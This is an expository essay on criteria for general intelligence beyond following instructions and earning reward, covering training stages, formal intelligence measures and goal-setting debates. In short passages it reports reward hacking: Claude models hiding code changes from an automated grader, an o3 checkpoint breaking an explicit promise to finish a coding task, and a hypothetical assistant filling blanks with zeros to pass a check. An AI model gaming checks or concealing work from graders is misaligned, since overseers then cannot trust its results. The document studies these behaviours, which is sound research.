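# Criteria for general intelligence beyond following instructions and optimising reward

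## What instructions and rewards are, and what might lie beyond them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Most discussion of AGI in 2026 is about language models, which are programs that take in and produce text and can operate other software when connected to it. Users steer these programs by giving instructions in words, and developers steer them during training with rewards, which are numbers that mark some outputs as better than others.

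Some researchers think a system could carry out every instruction and earn every reward and still not be generally intelligent. They say it must also cope without instructions or rewards, and a few require it to choose its own aims. Judging this view depends on knowing something about how instructions and rewards affect a model.

### How developers make a language model

In the first stage of training, a developer feeds a very large body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts those numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but does not answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training by reward, Verma (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?"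 A base model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often appear one after another. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model that completes text to respond to instructions. The developer collects instructions paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, again by raising the probability of each token that the demonstrator wrote. This works well for form and less well for judgement. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found the results thin, searched again and only then answered. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but that no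 list of demonstrations covers every case in which a second search is worthwhile.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with scores. The model produces several attempts at a prompt, each attempt is scored, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores can be based on human preferences. In that case, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate network, called a reward model, to predict their choices and then uses it to score new answers in bulk. The scores can also come from a program that checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Flattery has no effect on such a program, Verma notes, but it can still check the wrong thing.

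Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion more of selected material, then up to another 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger model, this took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, while fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine days. Commercial developers disclose less but follow the same outline. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, for example, describes pretraining, then post-training aimed at making the model an assistant, with hired workers selecting the answers they prefer.

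The training stages can overlap or be skipped. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base training, so a "base" model may already have been trained on plenty of both. They also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

It is debatable how much the last stage, reinforcement learning, adds. In Verma's runs, it raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries fell by about three. The model had become more reliable at what it could already do. These were small models trained on a small budget, so the result may not hold for the largest training runs, but it is a reason not to assume that every rise in reward reflects a new ability.

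### Where an instruction ends

Instruction following means doing what someone has explicitly requested and filling any gaps in the request as they would wish. Suppose a shop owner gives an assistant a spreadsheet of customers and types "tidy the data". The owner doesn't mention dates, but an assistant that puts them all into one format has followed the instruction, because anyone who wants tidy data wants consistent dates. Deleting exact duplicates is equally safe.

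Then the assistant reaches two rows for a J. Smith at one address, with different telephone numbers. Merging them is right if J. Smith has changed phones, but destroys a record if the rows belong to a father and son. Conventions about tidiness don't settle the matter, but the owner's purpose might, since one row per household is enough for posting a catalogue but not for chasing unpaid bills. The assistant now needs judgement, though it is still serving a request and can always ask. If it had access to the shop's files but no message of any kind, there would be no gaps in a request to fill, and anything it did well would depend on some other ability.

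A more detailed task specification can still accept a bad result. A task specification is everything that tells a system what counts as success: instructions, examples, a scoring rule or a checker. Suppose the owner adds a script that passes the file if it has no blank cells. An assistant can now pass by typing a zero into every blank, which makes the data worse. The owner cared about blank cells only because they made the list less usable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix means with ends in this way, because the people who design them build in their beliefs about how to reach a goal along with the goal itself.

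### Three things called reward

The count of blank cells could play three different parts, and people use the word "reward" for all of them.

The count could be an evaluator's score, which the owner checks afterwards to decide whether the job was good, without changing anything in the assistant. It could be a reward signal, which a developer feeds back during training to change the system's internal numbers. Or it could be the outcome the trained system steers towards even when other routes are open.

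The signal a system is trained on and the score it is judged by can diverge within a single project. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on exact answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The gap between the signal and the aim is harder to see, and philosophers also discuss it outside computing. de Font Reaulx asks what reward could correspond to in human beings and describes two conflicting demands on it. Reward has to be simple enough to serve as an innate update signal, but it also has to be something of basic value that an agent tries to achieve, and nothing guarantees that one quantity does both.

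The arithmetic of training shows why. In the simplest methods, after the model has produced an attempt $y$ at a prompt $x$, the change to its internal numbers $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the attempt more probable, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of a group of attempts. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline is 0.5, and the update makes the two successes more probable and the two failures less probable. If all four earn 0, nothing changes, which is why Verma warns against starting reinforcement learning on a model that cannot yet produce a passable attempt. Because the reward only multiplies the update, the model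 need not receive it as an input while it works, and could complete training without representing reward at all.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this point, comparing reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into a system. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away. The result is an agent disposed to tidy, rather than one that tidies because it wants reward. In a later forum thread, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a critic objects that the claim fails even for simple methods like the one above. Training can produce a network that itself contains a learning procedure, known as meta-learning, and that inner procedure may well work towards reward. The objection shows that training can produce a system that pursues reward, but not that it must do so.

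Reward optimisation means changing a system so that it earns more reward. Reward seeking is behaviour aimed at the reward, grade or score itself, even where that departs from what was asked. Every system trained by reinforcement learning has undergone reward optimisation, but whether a given system seeks reward is an empirical question.

Observing a system in training often doesn't reveal what motivates it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. Mallen and Shlegeris's 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that a system that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a bundle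 of learned habits and one with an unrelated long-term goal can all behave in ways that training favours. Its sequel, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently in use.

Anthropic (2026) reports that, in some training exercises, its Claude models hid code changes from the automated system grading their work so that the work would pass. This suggests that the models took the grader into account somewhere in their processing, but it does not show what they would have done if they had believed the grader used different criteria.

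Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested this by fine-tuning two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding job in which finishing meant breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A habit of finishing jobs would have produced similar rates in both copies, so the wider gap at the later checkpoint is good evidence that reward seeking can grow during training. However, the checkpoints came from a run without safety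 training, and the researchers treat reward seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task.

### Four capacities to look for

If a system can follow instructions and earn rewards, what might it still lack? Four candidates recur.

Goal inference is working out what counts as success when nobody has said what it is. A child playing an unfamiliar video game without a manual presses buttons, watches what happens and works out what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can do the same in a set of small games without instructions.

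Reward-free learning is learning how an environment works while it offers no reward, in a way that is useful later. For example, someone walks around a new town on a free afternoon. When she gets a toothache a week later, she goes straight to the dentist's office she passed on that walk.

Origination is producing a problem, concept or theory that neither the training data nor the task specification supplied. Gregor Mendel counted the offspring of crossed pea plants and explained the ratios by proposing that parents pass on discrete hereditary factors, a concept missing from the biology of his day.

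Goal-setting is adopting aims of one's own, as opposed to inferring or serving someone else's. For example, a retired bus driver might take up the cello without anyone asking him to.

The four are separable, though people tend to have all of them in some measure and so can easily treat them as a package. A good valet can infer his employer's wishes from an open suitcase and the weather without having any projects of his own. The bus driver's aim is his own but quite unoriginal. A chemist whose firm orders her to explain a failed reaction can invent a new concept while pursuing the firm's goal. The woman who knows the streets has learned nothing about what the people in them want. A player who sees a flag at the end of a level may guess that he should reach it without knowing how the level works.

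The same goes for the assistant with the shop's files and no message. It might infer from a half-finished letter that the owner is preparing a mailing, learn where things are in the folders, notice a pattern in returned goods that the trade has no name for, or begin a project of its own. An owner could be glad of the first three and alarmed by the last, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether an account of intelligence should include goal-setting. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) compares rival definitions. For Silver and colleagues (2021), intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, while for Roli and colleagues (2022), a truly general AI must "identify and refine its goals autonomously". A system that earned rewards flawlessly could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

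The test for each of the four capacities is whether it still operates once the instruction or the reward is gone, regardless of how the system acquired it. A system may acquire goal inference through reinforcement learning, much as a person may acquire it through years of paid work.

### Definition, criterion, test and pass mark

Claims that a machine is generally intelligent conflate a definition, a criterion, a test and a pass mark, which are easy to separate in a simpler case such as fluency in French. The definition of "fluent in French" is able to use the language with ease. A criterion is an observable property for deciding who fits the definition, such as following an unrehearsed conversation between native speakers. A test is a procedure that produces evidence on the criterion, such as a half-hour interview. A pass mark is the result that counts as enough, such as 80 points out of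 100. A mistake can enter at each step. For example, a candidate who has memorised the interviewer's usual questions can score 80 without being fluent.

Accounts of AGI often have some of these parts and lack others. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to set the human baseline. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, does specify a task, since a machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, but it comes with no explanation of why making coffee should indicate general intelligence. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person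 by text alone, had a clear procedure for decades. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, but the result barely made the news. By then, few people still accepted the criterion behind the test.

Disputes about general intelligence are often about criteria rather than results, so people can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whose criterion is the open-ended range of things one can ask of a model, told Musser that AGI arrived with language. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, holds that a truly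 intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet first.

The matter became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar declaration. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported Huang's declaration with some scepticism. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, but Brockman named no criterion for applying that definition. He left the verdict "up to the reader", as Constantin (2026) recorded in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

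## Formal definitions of intelligence: reward earned and efficiency of learning

Defining intelligence with an equation is one way to avoid leaving readers to judge whether a system is intelligent. Some equations add up the reward an agent earns in many different environments. Others measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, on the grounds that a developer can make a system score highly without making it very intelligent.

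### Adding up reward across every computable world

Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known equation for intelligence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and developed it further in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that nearly all of them describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings that it does not fully know. They therefore defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

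To make this precise, they had to decide how the agent learns its goal. They had the environment send the agent a reward, a number showing how good its current situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment can give reward for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Building the goal in would have limited each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would have excluded agents that don't understand language, such as dogs and cats. The agent perceives its reward while it acts, whereas a language model in training need not perceive its reward at all.

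One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is an action, the way the coins land is an observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

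The measure itself is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
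- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to earn in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length has high complexity because a program has to spell it out.
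- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

Because total reward is capped at 1, the equation doesn't need a separate setting for how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Under the cap, the rewards in each environment have to dwindle over time, so that weighting is already part of the environment.

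To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with $K = 3$ and weight 1/8, and a more complex one with $K = 5$ and weight 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 in both.

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.1) \approx 0.116 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.5) \approx 0.078$$

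An unweighted average would give both agents 0.5. The weighting favours A because A specialises in the simple world. Specialists in complex worlds score badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent in an unknown world must also choose between explanations, and the weights ensure that preferring simple ones raises its score on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence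 and decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100, so the "wide range of environments" is narrower in practice than the equation suggests.

The choice of reference computer causes more trouble. Switching to another one changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking. In the toy case, a second computer might put the complexities at 5 and 3 instead of 3 and 5. Agent A would then score about 0.041, below agent B's unchanged score of 0.078.

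*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that changing the reference computer can almost completely reverse agents' scores. The paper studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score when the score is based on the same reference computer as its own weights. On a different reference computer, it can score close to zero. This happens if that computer has a very short program for a world that gives no reward forever if the agent's first move is the one AIXI would make, and full reward forever otherwise. By a similar construction, an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

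Such computers are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding them. One could require that a new computer and a standard one be able to imitate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the measure was meant to be free of human choices. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference computers to matter little for highly capable agents. Hutter, who devised AIXI, later accepted with Leike that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

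### The case that reward covers everything

Legg and Hutter use reward to stand in for goals. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that this loses nothing. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

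In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton applied their reward-based definition of intelligence to all the abilities associated with it. For example, a robot that earned a point for each parcel it delivered in a crowded city, and nothing for anything else, would have to recognise doors, remember streets and predict what people will do to earn many points. When a label was smudged, it would have to work out whom the sender meant. It would benefit from noticing a short cut on a trip that earned no points, and it might invent a new way of stacking parcels. On this view, goal inference, reward-free learning and origination all develop because they help an agent earn reward in a rich enough world. Goal-setting fits less well, because the robot can choose its intermediate aims but the points determine its final one.

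*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that reinforcement learning researchers use the word "goal" both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. It calls the first usage limiting. The reward hypothesis is true only if the two usages coincide, meaning that for every accomplishment someone might want, there is a reward whose maximisation amounts to wanting it.

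### Goals that a single reward cannot express

Sometimes no such reward exists. Bowling and colleagues describe counterexamples that Abel and others published in 2021. These concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience.

In one counterexample, a walker can go to the shop by a bridge or a tunnel, and doesn't mind which as long as she comes home by the other. Separate rewards for each leg can't express this preference. For "out by bridge, back by tunnel" to beat "bridge both ways", the tunnel must earn more than the bridge on the way home, but for "out by tunnel, back by bridge" to beat "tunnel both ways", the bridge must earn more. The conflict disappears if the reward can depend on a record of how she went out, and Abel and others showed in 2022 that enlarging the agent's state in this way resolves such cases.

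The other counterexample is a preference about situations that never arise. An employer may prefer a guard who would refuse a bribe to one who would accept it, even if nobody ever offers one. The two guards then behave identically, so a reward based on what happens cannot distinguish between them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because they take goals to be about outcomes. That is reasonable for defining success at a task, but it leaves out how someone would act in situations that never arise, which people care about when they decide whom to trust.

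Their main result gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and require five things of it:

- Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
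- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that

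$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $u$ is the value of a history, $t$ is a first step and $h$ is what follows it. They also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms of rational choice, and they are enough to guarantee that some kind of reward can express the goal. At each step, the agent can receive a reward equal to the change in the value of the whole history, though calculating this reward may require a complete memory of the past. The walker's goal breaks only the fifth condition, so a reward can still express it, though not a Markov reward.

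Goals that break the other conditions are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest fares possible while keeping the expected accident risk at or below 1%. Driving slowly earns 10 with no risk. Driving fast earns 20 but exceeds the limit with a risk of 2%, so the company prefers slow driving. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with leaving the taxi in the garage, which earns nothing and risks nothing. The fast mixture earns 10 at a risk of exactly 1%, while the slow mixture earns only 5. The company now prefers the fast mixture, so its goal violates independence, and no single reward can represent it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and note that people could object to a reward for a taxi more simply, because it is unclear how to trade safety against punctuality and energy use at all.

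Some values may not trade off against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can represent only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values. Two values are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal, as some philosophers think of justice and mercy. They are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. The completeness axiom rules out incomparable values, and the continuity axiom rules out a value so important that no lesser gain justifies any risk of losing it.

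In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) quote Silver and his co-authors as holding that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors treated methods that keep several rewards separate as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues disagree, and the taxi example supports them, because people commonly want a limit on risk and no choice of weights reproduces it.

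These results show that some goals cannot be expressed as a single number, but not that a system needs anything besides reward to be intelligent. A machine that could achieve every goal meeting the five conditions would be extremely capable, and which goals are exceptions depends on how they are described. The theorem also does not address learning, since a suitable reward can exist without any practical way to train a system to earn it.

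### Measuring how a system acquired its skill

Another objection to measuring intelligence by reward concerns how a system achieves its score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that many researchers in the 1970s expected a champion chess program to need planning, learning and other general abilities, because human players do. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of these abilities, and its methods were useful for little besides similar board games.

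Chollet describes two ways a developer can give a system skill without making it intelligent. The developer can work out the solution and build it in, but then the intelligence belongs to the developer. Or the developer can supply so much training data that the system rarely meets anything new. Given enough examples, even a lookup table that stores past situations and copies the response to the nearest match could master any video game. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled such a lookup table, but his definition does not depend on that judgement.

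He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how far the tasks require generalisation. For a system $IS$ that has to reach an adequate level of skill $\theta_T$ on each task $T$, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The weight $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on the task. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that leads to adequate skill, and $P_C$ is its probability. The other three terms compare the system and its training with the shortest program that does the task adequately. The priors, $P$, are the fraction of that program's information that the system contained before training. The experience, $E$, is the amount of relevant, new information that training offered, added up step by step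 and divided by the program's length. The generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to supply given both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled false and the point at 0.15 true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. The simplest behaviour that would have scored perfectly in the past can therefore be poor preparation for the future. Chollet makes the same point about a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible.

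Three hypothetical systems all reach the same adequate skill on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The fast learner starts with 10 of those bits and learns the other 90 the first time they appear. The slow learner starts with the same 10 but needs to see the other 90 three times. The third system's developer has built in 90 bits, so it has only 10 to learn. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the task's value multiplied by its skill threshold is 1 and that each system has a single course of training.

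| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Prepared by its developer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three would tie on a test of final skill, but the fast learner ranks highest on efficiency of learning. The slow learner ranks lower because it has more experience, since information it failed to absorb is counted again when it reappears. The prepared system has the same total of priors and experience as the fast learner, but it ranks lower because its developer left so little of the problem for it to solve.

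Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. They wanted a measure that favoured no species, whereas he thinks that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks and that the human range is the only one researchers can sensibly use. For example, people are very good at finding short routes through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

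*Universal Intelligence* quotes Pei Wang's 1995 definition of intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Suppose two systems dispatch ambulances and achieve the same response times. One has a complete map and enough computers to try every possible plan. The other has an outdated map and two seconds to decide, and it improves as reports come in. Only the second system fits Wang's definition, but response times alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

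Legg and Hutter call the clause about resources "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by resources, but a weaker one against Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with scarce resources and does not rate it as more intelligent for having fewer. Legg and Hutter also remark that solving a problem by trying a vast number of solutions might not take much intelligence. Their measure reflects how quickly an agent learns from what it observes, but it places no limit on the computing the agent does between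 observations.

Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 survey of the field, also starts from adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Two systems might predict the tides in a harbour equally well, one by fitting a curve to fifty years of readings, and the other by deciding where to place its gauges, suspecting that the Moon was involved and looking for evidence against that idea. Only the second would be working as a scientist does. Of the definitions here, Bennett's comes closest to requiring origination, but it still needs a test that distinguishes research from very good curve-fitting.

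### Whether efficiency goes beyond reward

Under Chollet's definition, every task still has a scoring function that returns a single number, and someone has to decide how much each task is worth. Chollet expressly leaves open why the system should try to do well. A defender of the reward hypothesis could define a new reward equal to Chollet's measure, and the most intelligent system would again be the one that earned the most reward.

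This reply is mistaken because an evaluator's score is not the same as a reward signal. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent perceives its reward and can use it to guide its actions, whereas in Chollet's, the evaluator holds the score and the feedback given to the system may include all, some or none of it.

The two approaches also rate some machines differently. Leike and Hutter note that a program could do well on the universal measure by storing what AIXI would do in every situation that can arise within a fixed number of steps. With a long enough table, its score can be arbitrarily close to AIXI's. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, saying that they do not care whether a successful agent is clever or an absurdly large table of precomputed answers. By Chollet's measure, the table would score almost nothing because it held the solutions from the start. The second approach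 therefore goes beyond reward in that it can distinguish systems that earn the same reward everywhere.

The two definitions only partly cover the four capacities: learning without reward, inferring goals, forming new concepts and setting goals. Legg and Hutter's environments include worlds that give no reward for a thousand steps and then reward knowledge of the layout, so reward-free learning raises an agent's score, but only because a reward eventually follows. Chollet's framework allows tasks with no feedback, which leaves room for goal inference. Under both definitions, a new concept counts only if it improves performance. Neither includes a term for goal-setting, because Legg and Hutter's environments supply the goal and Chollet's evaluator picks the tasks. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences without an objective, but this argument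 would still hold if the agent set its own objective.

### What an equation can establish about a real system

Nobody can calculate either measure for an actual machine, because both rely on the length of the shortest program that does a given task, and no general procedure can find that length. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, which no finite set of checks can confirm. If they had defined randomness as passing certain checks, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. In the same way, test designers can aim at a demanding definition of intelligence and use it to see where a test falls short.

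Real tests have to approximate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that building a practical test was "not straightforward". Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is open-ended and that no number or list of numbers measures it, although one can measure aspects of it, including skill at achieving goals.

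An equation can still settle some arguments without a measurement. It can show that one idealised agent must outscore another, as the crude table-keeping program outscores Deep Blue. It can also show that an inference is invalid. Under Chollet's definition, a high score alone does not establish efficient learning, because systems can reach the same score after very different amounts of preparation. But a proof about an equation cannot show that the equation captures what people mean by intelligence, or that a particular product satisfies it.

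Formal definitions of intelligence are especially hard to turn into measurements for language models. One can treat what a model learned from its training text either as part of the initial system or as experience of the task, and Chollet's formula can give different results in the two cases. He tried to avoid such problems in his benchmark, the ancestor of ARC-AGI-3, by using new puzzles that assume only the knowledge he believed humans are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and space. He also wrote that AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take a test of this kind. By that rule, a language model's score on such puzzles shows what it can do with everything it has read but does not measure how efficiently it learns.

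## Arguments over whether intelligence must set its own goals

Some researchers object that definitions like Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, in which the goal comes from outside the system, leave out how people find and define problems before solving them. For example, a village doctor who sees three patients with the same rash might wonder about the well and test the water without being asked. She has noticed that something is wrong, decided that it matters and worked out what would count as an answer. If general intelligence covers the whole range of human thought, it must include these steps, which a machine never takes if it always receives its problems from someone else.

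Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, object to Legg and Hutter's definition. They argue that general intelligence starts with forming or identifying problems, so an agent restricted to a given goal cannot be fully general. Giving the agent one goal that covers everything would not help, because whatever served one part of that goal would damage another. For example, no action would help both to preserve a forest and to clear it.

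### Who picks the problem

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat drew up an influential list of what general intelligence involves in his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adopts it as a minimum:

- reasoning, especially drawing inferences
- solving problems
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- defining and adjusting goals autonomously
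- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of the knowledge acquired

According to Jaeger, researchers can properly formalise only the first three. Roitblat complains about the division of labour between people and machines. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, he writes that computers will need "the capability to define and structure their own problems" to achieve general intelligence.

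In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) calls the work people do for a model its "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the prompt and the choice of problem, and only one from the machine, the adjustment of its parameters. He compares this to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finishing line and walks across it.

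One of Roitblat's examples is a set of visual puzzles devised by Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to name a feature that every drawing in one group has and every drawing in the other lacks. In 2018, a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well on a simplified version. He trained it on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, then had it choose which of two pictures belonged with a group. This replaced an open question with a choice between two answers, and Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev.

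Finding the right way to represent a problem can take most of the effort of solving it, and Roitblat thinks a general intelligence must do this for itself. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trying arrangements one by one could take a very long time. Considering the colours of the squares shows that the task is impossible, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour.

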